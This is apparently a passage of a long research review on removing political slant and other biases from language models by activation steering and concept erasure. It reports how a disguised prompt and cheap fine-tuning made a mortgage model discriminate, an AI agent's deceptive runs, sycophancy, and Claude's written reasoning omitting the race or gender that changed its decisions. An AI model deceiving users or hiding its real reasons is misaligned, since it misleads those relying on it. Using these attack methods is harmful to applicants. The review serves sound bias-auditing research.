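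Ablation sets the projection to zero, but zero isn't necessarily politically neutral. The midpoint edit would set it halfway between the parties, which in Tam's data is the middle of what members of Congress posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2023. Data from voting records, news outlets or ordinary voters could give a different midpoint.

None of these experiments tried the midpoint edit, which worked better than ablation in Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring. In political writing, though, the edit could make opposing arguments harder to tell apart. When Mistral wrote a two-sided essay on abortion, Kim and colleagues' probe scores changed with the side it was presenting. Fixing the projection at one value would remove that difference.

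A developer could avoid choosing a midpoint by testing pushes of different strengths and keeping the one at which graders rate the answers as neutral on average. This would suit Kim and colleagues' three models, because they all wrote slightly liberal essays without a push. But an average can hide large differences between topics. In this invented example, 1 is very liberal, 4 is neutral and 7 is very conservative.

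| Topic | Rating without a push | Change per unit of strength | Rating at strength 11 | Strength needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.55 | 20 |
| Free speech | 3.6 | 0.01 | 3.71 | 40 |
| Trade | 4.4 | 0.03 | 4.73 | −13 |

At a strength of 11, the average rating is 4.0, but none of the topics is neutral. Trade is further from the centre than before. Free speech would need a strength of 40 to become neutral, well into the range where Kim and colleagues' models mostly wrote incoherent text.

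A model's political position before steering also depends on the language. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to seven unsteered models in 14 languages. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, answers differed significantly on the social axis for 53 of the 91 language pairs. The smaller version's Turkish answers were on the authoritarian right, whereas most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left in English. A rightward push chosen to centre the English answers would probably move answers like the Turkish ones further from the centre.

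Even within one language, a model's starting point may not be fixed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the wording of a question, the answer format and the way of asking can all change a model's measured position, and that its method does not reveal a hidden ideology behind the answers. If a model has no single underlying position, its distance from the centre depends on how it is measured.

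Using several directions solves part of the problem. Hu and colleagues intervened in eight models with a separate direction for each of their four political dimensions, so that a correction on taxes need not affect religion. But each direction then needs its own neutral point and strength.

### Why a push can backfire

Steering can also work on average but move a model the wrong way on some prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this with 40 datasets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, mostly not about politics. They computed each steering vector as the average difference between the activations for the two options. They added it to Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 at several strengths and measured how much this changed the model's preference on each question.

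In several datasets, the push had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The average can still shift in the intended direction. For example, if a push to the right moves 55% of answers 2 points to the right and the other 45% 1 point to the left, the average shift is 0.65 points to the right.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant features. Even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the order of the options, some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". Steering also worked less well, on average, when the prompt differed from the one used to compute the vector. This matters for any edit that a company applies to every prompt a chatbot receives, because those prompts vary widely.

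*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used 36 datasets and Llama 2 to identify two measurements that help predict whether a steering vector will be reliable. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

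The earlier example of guns and abortion shows how this could happen in politics. The activation's second entry is 1 for "restrict" and −1 for "permit", so the step from a right-leaning text to a left-leaning one is (0, 2) on guns and (0, −2) on abortion. If 60% of the training examples are about guns, the average step is (0, 0.4), and the vector points towards "restrict". Adding it to a similar mix of texts moves the 60% about guns to the left and the 40% about abortion to the right. Both of Braun's measurements would indicate a problem here, because the individual steps point in opposite directions and left-leaning and right-leaning texts overlap heavily along the average step.

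Researchers could run these checks on a political direction before using it to steer. Tam's results give some reason to expect problems, since the mean difference separated the parties' tweets much less well than the probe did. This is only weak evidence, because Tam pushed along the probe's direction, not the mean difference.

Braun also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector that changes a model's politics isn't necessarily the model's only political direction, and removing it may leave others that work just as well.

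A failed push is also hard to interpret. *Beyond the Surface (2025)* uses steerability to gauge a model's "ideological depth", and its findings suggest that this property can be measured. But Tan and colleagues found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. If a push doesn't change a model's answers on free speech, the model's views may be firmly established, or the vector may be a poor match for that topic.

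### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have erased left–right slant from a language model's activations and then trained new nonlinear probes to look for it. Tam edited the partisan direction but did not retrain a probe, and the most thorough tests of erasure used gender, dialect and similar labels. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase politics as a topic, rather than left–right slant, and measured how this changed the models' refusal rate.

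A convincing experiment would need several parts:

1. Fit LEACE to party labels at every layer, from the bottom up, using texts by one set of politicians, and test on texts by others.
2. Train new linear probes and several kinds of nonlinear probe on the edited activations. Test them at later layers too, and among texts that share a topic and a stance.
3. Have the edited model answer paired political prompts and neutral questions. Use the same graders for the unedited model, and include people from both parties.
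4. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions, to show how much of any change comes from damaging the model.
5. Check whether the edited model can still explain what each side believes.

The results for probes and answers could easily conflict. Nonlinear probes might still recover party while the answers become more even-handed, which would suggest that the model had relied mainly on the linear information. Or every probe might fail to recover party while the answers still favour one side, in which case the slant would probably be a constant tendency, which a party probe can't detect.

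The experiment should take few resources. The tweets Tam used are publicly available, Tam ran every experiment on a single GPU, and LEACE needs only averages and covariances from activations like those Tam collected. Grading the answers would probably take more effort than the edit, especially with human raters from both parties.

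## A model that answers neutrally with its partisan direction intact

Companies already make language models sound balanced without removing any direction. They first train a model to predict the next word of a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. Then, in alignment training, they train the base model on example answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Meta published Llama 3.1 8B both before and after alignment training. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the two versions to find out what happens to the partisan direction when a model learns to answer neutrally.

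### Before and after alignment training

Tam gave both versions the same 84 prompts. Some mentioned abortion or organisations such as Planned Parenthood, and others were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings or cooking a steak. For each prompt, Tam projected the activation at layer 18 onto the partisan direction. A positive projection is Republican and a negative one is Democratic.

The highest and lowest scores were 1.753 apart in the base model and about 0.4 apart in the aligned model, which consistently gave balanced answers.

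Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to check which features were active, focusing on the five that had responded almost only to one party's tweets. In the base model, the feature for attacks on the Biden administration was active on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. Another, which responds most to tweets about social justice, was active on six prompts, though three of those were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the aligned model, all five features were exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

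That change is smaller than it sounds, because these features were rarely active in the base model either. In the aligned model, they still respond to partisan tweets, though not to these prompts. Tam originally identified them in that model, from the tweets that activated them most.

Alignment training changed much more than the political features. Across the 84 prompts, 706 different features were active in the base model and 244 in the aligned one. On an average prompt, the two versions shared only about 18 of their 64 active features. The narrower range of partisan scores may therefore be part of a general change. If scores along unrelated directions, such as one for sentence length, also shrank to about a quarter of their former range, the narrowing is not specific to politics.

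### Why the aligned model scores slightly Republican

The aligned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero. This is odd because the model's answers, if they lean at all, tend to lean left. Tam explains the score by splitting it into parts. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a constant vector, the active features and an error, so the activation's projection is the sum of these three parts' projections.

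| Part | Average contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The constant is the same for every prompt, including the one about steak. The autoencoder learned it from the tweets by members of Congress, and Tam interprets it as the centre of that collection. The figure of 0.114 therefore reflects where those tweets lie along the partisan direction.

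On a typical prompt, the features nearly cancel out: about 34 push the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it back by 0.191, which leaves a net push of 0.041. One feature accounts for 79% of that net push. It responds most to tweets with numbered points, cited statistics and the tone of an official investigation, on topics from the withdrawal from Afghanistan to civil rights. Republicans wrote 18 of its top 20 tweets. Tam concludes that the feature represents formal style, which alignment training encourages, and that it counts as Republican only because Republicans used that style more in this collection.

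This explanation is plausible but not certain. A feature with 18 Republican tweets in its top 20 could respond to something partisan as well as to the format. Researchers could check this by running formal texts with no political content, such as instruction manuals, through the model. The size of the constant also depends on the autoencoder. If Tam had trained it on encyclopedia articles, the total would still be 0.169, but it would probably be divided differently between the constant and the features.

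The breakdown shows that zero on this scale isn't the neutral point. With no active features and no error, the score would be 0.114, so a prompt would need features that lean Democratic on balance to reach zero. Zero also isn't generally the probe's dividing line between the parties, because a logistic regression adds a constant to the projection before it classifies a text.

Ablation therefore changes very little in the aligned model. It moves the projection by 0.169 on an average prompt, while the strongest push along the full direction in Tam's next test moves it by 12.

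### Pushing single features in both models

The scores and features show only that alignment training changed the activations. Tam tested whether it also changed how the model uses them by pushing both versions in the same way and comparing their outputs.

1. Tam took the vectors of five features and scaled each to length 1. Two represent policy (anti-Biden rhetoric and progressive advocacy), and three represent style.
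2. While each version wrote, Tam added one of these vectors at layer 18, at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. The full partisan direction served as a control.
3. Each version did this for 12 prompts on political, scientific and everyday subjects, which produced 360 texts per version.

The table summarises the examples that Tam prints, all at a strength of 6. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

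| Prompt | Feature added | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI programs in the federal government are | anti-Biden rhetoric | a joke, and really about race | designed to promote diversity and respect for differences |
| DEI programs in the federal government are | progressive advocacy | a moral imperative | designed to promote diversity and remove barriers for marginalised groups |
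| Abortion access in America should be | progressive advocacy | a right, which a ban on federal funding denies to the poor | a complex issue on which people have various perspectives |
| The best way to cook a steak is | anti-Biden rhetoric | to sear it, then finish it in the oven | a matter of preference, with some common methods |

On DEI, the two features led the base model to opposite conclusions, while the aligned model's text hardly changed. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the causal link between partisan structure and what the model writes, but left the structure in place. Tam calls this neutrality, the "mask" of the title, functional rather than structural. Anything that gets around the training could bring the partisanship back. Tam suggests this might happen if signs of a user's politics build up in the activations over a long conversation.

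Both printed passages on DEI from the aligned model sound calm, but they give the programs' stated aims and none of the objections. Many opponents of DEI would probably not find their view fairly included, which Stray's definition of neutrality requires. As with ablation, Tam gives examples but no ratings.

### Disconnected or only quieter

Part of Tam's evidence that the structure survived is that each push moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both versions. But this would happen in any model. If h is the activation, d the feature's vector, ω the partisan direction and α the strength, the new score is

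(h + αd)·ω = h·ω + α(d·ω)

The change, α(d·ω), doesn't depend on h, so adding the same vector to the activations of a model that had never seen a political text would change the score just as much. Tam notes that the shifts depend only on this product but cites them as a sign that the aligned model's representations respond to steering.

Pushing along the policy features also moved the score only about an eighth as far as pushing along the full direction. At a strength of 6, the anti-Biden feature moved it by 1.46 and the progressive feature by 1.28 the other way, while the full direction moved it by 12. This comparison is uncertain, because a push of strength 6 along a direction of length 1 should move the projection onto that direction by 6, not 12. Depending on where the extra factor of two comes from, the anti-Biden feature is between an eighth and a quarter as effective as an equally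 long push along the full direction.

Tam's earlier pushes along the full direction changed the aligned model's text, for example on Medicare for All. If alignment training had cut the link between the partisan direction and the output, those pushes should not have changed the text.

In Tam's favour, a shift of 1.46 is more than three times the range of the aligned model's scores on the 84 prompts, yet the text stayed calm. Strength was set as a share of the activation's length in the earlier experiments and as a fixed length in the later ones, so comparing them requires knowing how long the activations are. The most useful evidence would be graded texts from both versions after equal pushes along the full direction. Tam included that direction in the test, but the printed examples all come from single features.

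Alignment training could have produced the neutral answers in two ways. It may have stopped later layers from using partisan information, as "disconnected" suggests. Or it may have made the model write less of that information into its activations on ordinary prompts, while later layers still respond to whatever is there. The inactive features, the narrow range of scores and the strong effects of pushing the full direction fit the second explanation better. The feature test fits the first, unless the aligned model is harder to push in any direction. Tam describes its resistance as universal, so it may have little to do with politics. Pushing both versions along features for humour or anger, for example, would show whether the resistance is specific to politics.

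### One direction for two models

The comparison also measures the base model with a partisan direction and policy features taken from the aligned model. Tam fitted the direction on the aligned model only, and the features evidently come from that model too, since they have the same numbers as in that earlier work. If the base model represents politics differently, its scores may mean something else, and some of its 706 active features may reflect the autoencoder's poor fit to unfamiliar activations.

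Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the missing check for two other concepts, fitting a separate direction in each of the same two Llama models. The first concept was whether a statement is true. The base and aligned models had very similar directions for it. A probe trained on the base model classified the aligned model's activations about as well as the aligned model's own probe did, with a difference of under four percentage points on all six datasets.

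For the second concept, refusal of harmful requests, the two models' directions had little in common. The table shows how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests the aligned model refused.

| Edit to the aligned model | No edit | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal direction, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Add the refusal direction, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |

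The base model's direction hardly worked in the aligned model, but Du and colleagues report that the aligned model's direction was effective in the base model. A direction from an aligned model can therefore steer a base model whose own direction is quite different. Tam's policy features may have steered the base model in this way, so their effect doesn't show that the model represented politics with those features before alignment training.

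Politics could resemble either concept. A model probably learns which party says what in its first stage of training, just as it learns facts, and later learns to avoid taking sides, just as it learns to refuse. This would fit Tam's account, but Du and colleagues didn't test a political direction. Testing one would mean running the congressional tweets through both versions, fitting a direction in each, and checking whether each direction works in the other. Both versions would also need the prompts in the same format, because the chat format ends every prompt with the same few tokens, and recording activations there could make the aligned model's scores look more alike than they are.

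### Evidence from other models

*The Neutral Mask* covers one small model from 2024. Tam warns that other training methods may leave a different pattern, and gives Grok, which has a distinctive editorial voice, as an example. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of activations and answers on another model, but several studies are relevant to parts of it.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers before and after alignment training. They showed each model posts by politicians and asked whether it supported the position, opposed it, was neutral or was not sure.

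| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

All three changed in the direction Tam describes. But the same Llama that gave Tam balanced answers chose "neutral" only about one time in nine, although the option was always available. Its balance may be a writing habit that doesn't carry over to direct questions about its stance.

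The results for OLMo 3, however, suggest that alignment training doesn't have to make a model more neutral. Its developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, so Ceron and colleagues could follow its positions on eight policy issues from the base model through two stages of alignment training. The positions changed in strength but not in direction. The data for the first stage contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main body of earlier training text. The base model's answers were weak and inconsistent, though, and because the test measured only agreement or disagreement, OLMo might still write balanced essays.

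Research on Chinese political censorship supports the idea that a model can hold information without acting on it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detecting a sensitive topic from the learned policy for responding to it. Probes on one model, Yi-1.5-9B, accurately detected whether a question was politically sensitive, but the model never refused such questions in English. Another model answered them in English but refused some of them in Chinese. Frank studied sensitive topics, not left–right slant, and mostly compared different models rather than one model before and after training.

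Frank also gives a reason to be careful with Tam's 12 steering prompts, since results from small prompt sets can be unreliable. One model censored questions about China more often than matched questions about the West, by 88 percentage points on eight prompts but by 9 points on 32.

Instructions can also hide information without removing it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention certain concepts. The models avoided the words, but probes could still recover the concepts, which continued to influence the text. The study used instructions rather than training, so it supports only the general idea that a model can retain a concept it doesn't mention.

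Tam's warning that neutrality is fragile has more direct support. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave models questions from the Political Compass. The models chose the neutral answer 37.93% of the time by default, but only 1.92% of the time under one political framing and less than 1% under extreme authoritarian or libertarian framings. A model that takes a side when the prompt calls for one may just be following instructions, but its neutral default didn't show that it had lost the ability to tell the sides apart.

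### Neutral answers without removal

If Tam's account is right, a model can give balanced answers without losing its partisan direction. The aligned Llama does so, at least on Tam's prompts, while a probe can still detect party from its activations. That one example is enough, even if "disconnected" is the wrong word and the base model had a different direction.

The same example shows that balanced answers are no evidence that the direction is gone. If an aligned model already gave balanced answers before the edit, it may well give them afterwards, whether the edit removed all of the direction, removed none of it or missed the relevant layer. Even comparing its answers with the unedited model's may show little, because ordinary prompts leave little room for improvement.

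Removing the partisan direction might still make neutrality harder to undo. If political framings work through that direction, a model without it should keep answering neutrally under the framings that cut neutral answers from 38% to 2%. The base model would be a better test of whether removal produces neutrality, because its answers still take sides and any improvement would be visible.

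## What the findings imply for editing other values through representations

Political slant may be unusually hard to edit out. Editing a direction can work well even if it leaves some information about the concept in the model, as long as people agree on what shouldn't affect the output and can count how often it does. Hiring meets both conditions because people agree that an applicant's name shouldn't decide who gets an interview, and anyone can test whether it does.

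### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real CVs from the information technology sector. They varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the interview rates of Black and White applicants differed by at most about two percentage points.

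They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers website. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

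To reduce the bias, they applied the midpoint edit to four open models:

1. Run invented decision scenarios about people of different races and genders through the model, and average each group's activations at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction for race and one for gender.
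3. While the model reads a CV, set every activation's projection onto each direction to the midpoint between the groups, at every token and every layer.

After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. The table shows what else changed, with interview rates from the realistic setting.

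| Model | Knowledge test, before | Knowledge test, after | Interview rate, before | Interview rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Raising the less favoured group to the level of the favoured one moves the average by only half the gap between them, and every gap was far too small to produce that rise. The edit made the model treat the groups alike, but it also raised interview rates across all groups.

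A new linear probe could probably still detect race after the edit, because dividing by the standard deviations means the direction the edit removes no longer lines up with the difference between the group averages. The decisions still became nearly equal, which suggests the models had relied on race mainly through the part the edit removed.

### When leftover information matters

Leftover information can still be a risk if someone finds a way to make the model use it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for this risk in mortgage decisions by an unedited Gemma-3 12B. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. But the average difference between the paired activations grew from layer to layer, reaching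 a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

Adding 40 times this average difference at a middle layer reversed nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names. Pushing in the opposite direction rarely reversed denials for applicants with Black names. These results are hard to interpret because the push was so large, about 40% of the size of an activation. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors computed from pairs of names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

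Their test with prompts is more practical. A second model searched for instructions to the mortgage model that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective prompt told the model to consider the applicant's name, and produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. Of the four most effective prompts, the two that didn't mention names produced gaps of only 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. So the largest gaps partly show a model following a thinly disguised instruction to discriminate.

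Leftover information may not matter much for a bank that always uses the same prompt, because the bank can test that prompt. It matters more for a chatbot whose users write their own instructions.

### A gender edit with a shifting zero point

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) reduced gender bias by ablating a direction at a single layer. They replaced explicitly gendered words in half of a dataset of sentences, then asked eight models which gender each sentence indicated. For each sentence, they subtracted the probability of male words from that of female words. Their bias score is the root mean square of these differences, so it is 0 if the model never favours either gender and 1 if it is always certain.

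The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 before the edit and from 0.02 to 0.37 afterwards. Mistral-Nemo 12B improved most, from 0.65 to 0.02, while OLMo 2 7B went from 0.63 to 0.37. To find the direction, Cyberey and colleagues gave more weight to sentences on which the model had a stronger preference. This weighting worked better than a plain difference between averages in six of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted method lowered the score to 0.32, and the plain difference lowered it only to 0.60.

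A lower score isn't always an improvement. When a sentence states that someone is a woman, the model should keep that information, and a lower score can mean that the edit removed it.

The direction transferred to a new task, filling in missing pronouns, only after an adjustment. Most of Qwen 1.8B's activations on this task fell on the female side of zero, even for many sentences where "he" was the model's more likely answer. The edit corrected the male-biased answers too little as a result, and making it stronger didn't help. It worked better after the researchers subtracted the average activation of a third of the new task's examples, which moved the zero point to the centre of the new data. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also extends to racial bias.

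### Honesty, sycophancy and toxicity

Honesty is an easier target for edits than neutrality, because the edits push the model towards one end of a scale and don't need to find the middle. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) computed an honesty direction for Llama 3.3 70B from 50 scenarios in which the model had to tell a user about its own earlier mistake. Their two main methods edit only activations on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary. One moves them to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary.

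| New setting | Measure | No edit | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie | honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| A game in which two players must deceive the others | wins for the deceived side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| The same model after training on risky financial data | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

This is strong evidence of transfer, especially in the last row, where the direction came from the model before the harmful training. The game result is less direct, because the edited players may have lost by lying less or by playing worse. Side effects depended on the method. Adding a fixed amount to every activation lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. The fixed-target method also lowered them when used for honesty in Llama, because activations from ordinary prompts often lay near or below the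 honesty boundary.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) tested a similar edit on 216 deceptive runs by an AI agent. The edit made 121 of them honest and 7 unusable, and it didn't fix the other 88.

Other evidence suggests that honesty has more than one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including scientific facts, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes performed close to chance (AUC of about 0.55) on cases where a model changed its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general direction also exists.

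A direction that works well for detecting lies may still work poorly for preventing them. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along several directions and compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average, while the general truth direction lowered it by about 7%.

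Sycophancy can also have one direction or two, depending on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in to a false claim from adopting a user's opinion after initially staying neutral. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11, and a probe trained on false claims had an AUC of only 0.61 on opinions. Using two separate directions in Llama lowered opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

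For toxicity, *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that a direction computed from one collection of hateful text also reduced toxicity on another. But *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that methods developed in English often work worse in other languages and can suppress dialect and legitimate talk about identity.

### Why an essay about abortion is harder

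The table compares the targets on four points that affect whether a direction edit is likely to be good enough.

| Target | Do people agree on the label? | Is the correct output known? | Is the concept tied to content worth keeping? | Does one direction cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or gender in hiring | mostly, though names are a rough signal | the decision should be the same for both names | weakly | well enough in the models tested |
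| Honesty | mostly, where the facts are known | yes, for factual questions | yes, the model must still know what is false | partly |
| Sycophancy | more for facts than for opinions | more for facts than for opinions | yes, the model should accept valid corrections | in Gemma-3 12B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Toxicity | less in borderline cases | partly | yes, dialect and talk about identity | between some English datasets |
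| Political slant | on an author's party, but not on slant | rarely | strongly | probably not |

Judging whether a model is fair in hiring doesn't require knowing the correct decision for each applicant. Two people who disagree about whether a CV deserves an interview can still agree that the name shouldn't change the decision. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), experts' agreement on the labels was 88% in hiring, 92% in lending and 67% in medical triage.

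This reasoning fails when the attribute matters to the task. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) notes this limit in its own gender test, which assumes that a model should score both versions of a sentence alike. In an essay about abortion, the difference between the two sides is the subject, so almost every sentence should change if the prompt asks for the case against abortion instead of the case for it.

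The midpoint edit also has different effects in hiring and essay writing. In hiring, any shared value can make the decisions equal. If that value makes the model too generous, as may have happened with Gemma-3 12B, the employer can raise the standard for everyone. An essay has no later step to correct for the shared value, so any slant it introduces stays in the text.

In some tasks, a model's output should not depend on political party. If a CV mentions volunteering for a Republican or a Democratic campaign, for example, the interview decision should be the same either way. Editing a party direction is more likely to work in such tasks than in political writing, and an audit could count how often the decision still changes with the party.

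### What a test of a value edit should include

A convincing test needs to examine both the activations and the output, because either can look neutral when the other isn't.

1. **New linear probes.** Almost any edit defeats the probe that supplied the direction, so only a newly trained one can show whether other linear traces remain. It needs test examples that the edit wasn't fitted on.
2. **Nonlinear probes of several sizes and kinds.** *MANCE* retrains its probe during erasure because removing the easiest signal can expose another. Different kinds of probe also gave different results in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.
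3. **Probes within each topic.** Party can be undetectable overall but easy to detect among texts about guns. One topic's direction may also miss another's. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly.
4. **Probes at later layers and other positions.** Later layers can rebuild a concept, and other tokens can still hold it. Position also affects steering. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express various fears. Directions taken from one token near the end of the prompt worked for about 75% of the fears, but those from another token worked for only about 10%.
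5. **Random directions of the same strength.** Any large enough push can change a model's answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) therefore compares its sycophancy edits with ten random vectors of equal strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that even a random direction could steer a model on several tasks if the strength varied with the text.
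6. **Paired prompts that resemble real use.** Probes can't show whether the output is fair. Simple prompts may not either, since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding details about the employer. The audit should also report the overall level, such as the share of applicants who get interviews, because two groups can receive equal but worse treatment.
7. **Questions about the concept itself.** A general knowledge test could miss a model that has forgotten what the parties stand for. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), edits reduced gender and race bias by 6–34% without reducing accuracy at recognising names, so a model can lose some of a stereotype and keep the related knowledge.
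8. **New topics and languages.** The zero point can move, as it did for pronouns, and a method that helps with one attribute can harm another. The approach that worked for gender and race in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* increased bias about education by 75.5%.

Not every use needs all eight. An employer that cares only about equal decisions can focus mostly on the paired prompts and the checks for damage, but anyone claiming that an edit has removed a concept also needs the probes.

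### Training, instructions and audits

Training can make a model's outputs fairer without removing the concept, as Gemma's mortgage decisions suggest and as Tam argues for partisanship. More training can undo that fairness. Tripathy and Buckmann gave the mortgage model a strong bias against Black names by training just 5,888 added parameters on 500 pairs of applications, for less than a dollar of computing time. A direction edit is no more secure, because anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without the edit.

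Directions learned by training are also less useful for monitoring a model than steering directions. Hsu and colleagues compared steering with two common methods that train a small number of extra parameters. All three methods could change a model's behaviour. The steering directions detected the concept well, but the directions learned by training were only slightly better at this than random ones.

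Instructing the model is the easiest option, but it removes nothing from the activations. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to ignore race and gender, not to discriminate, or to imagine not knowing them. These instructions only partly reduced most of the biases. They also made the answers less similar to those the models gave when the prompt omitted race and gender.

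Where possible, it is therefore better to leave the information out than to ask a model to ignore it. An employer can delete names from CVs, although an applicant's college may still suggest their race. This doesn't work for an essay about abortion, because the topic itself is political.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared an instruction to stay truthful with steering at different places in the model. Steering the attention heads worked best. Steering the MLP layers sometimes did worse than the baseline, even though probes on those layers were very accurate.

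Audits don't remove anything either, and they cover only the prompts that someone thought to test. Reading a model's explanations adds little. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either. But of these methods, only audits measure what users receive, so developers need them whichever other method they choose. Customers who can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface usually can't probe or edit its activations, but they can still write instructions, choose carefully what to put in the prompt, and run audits.
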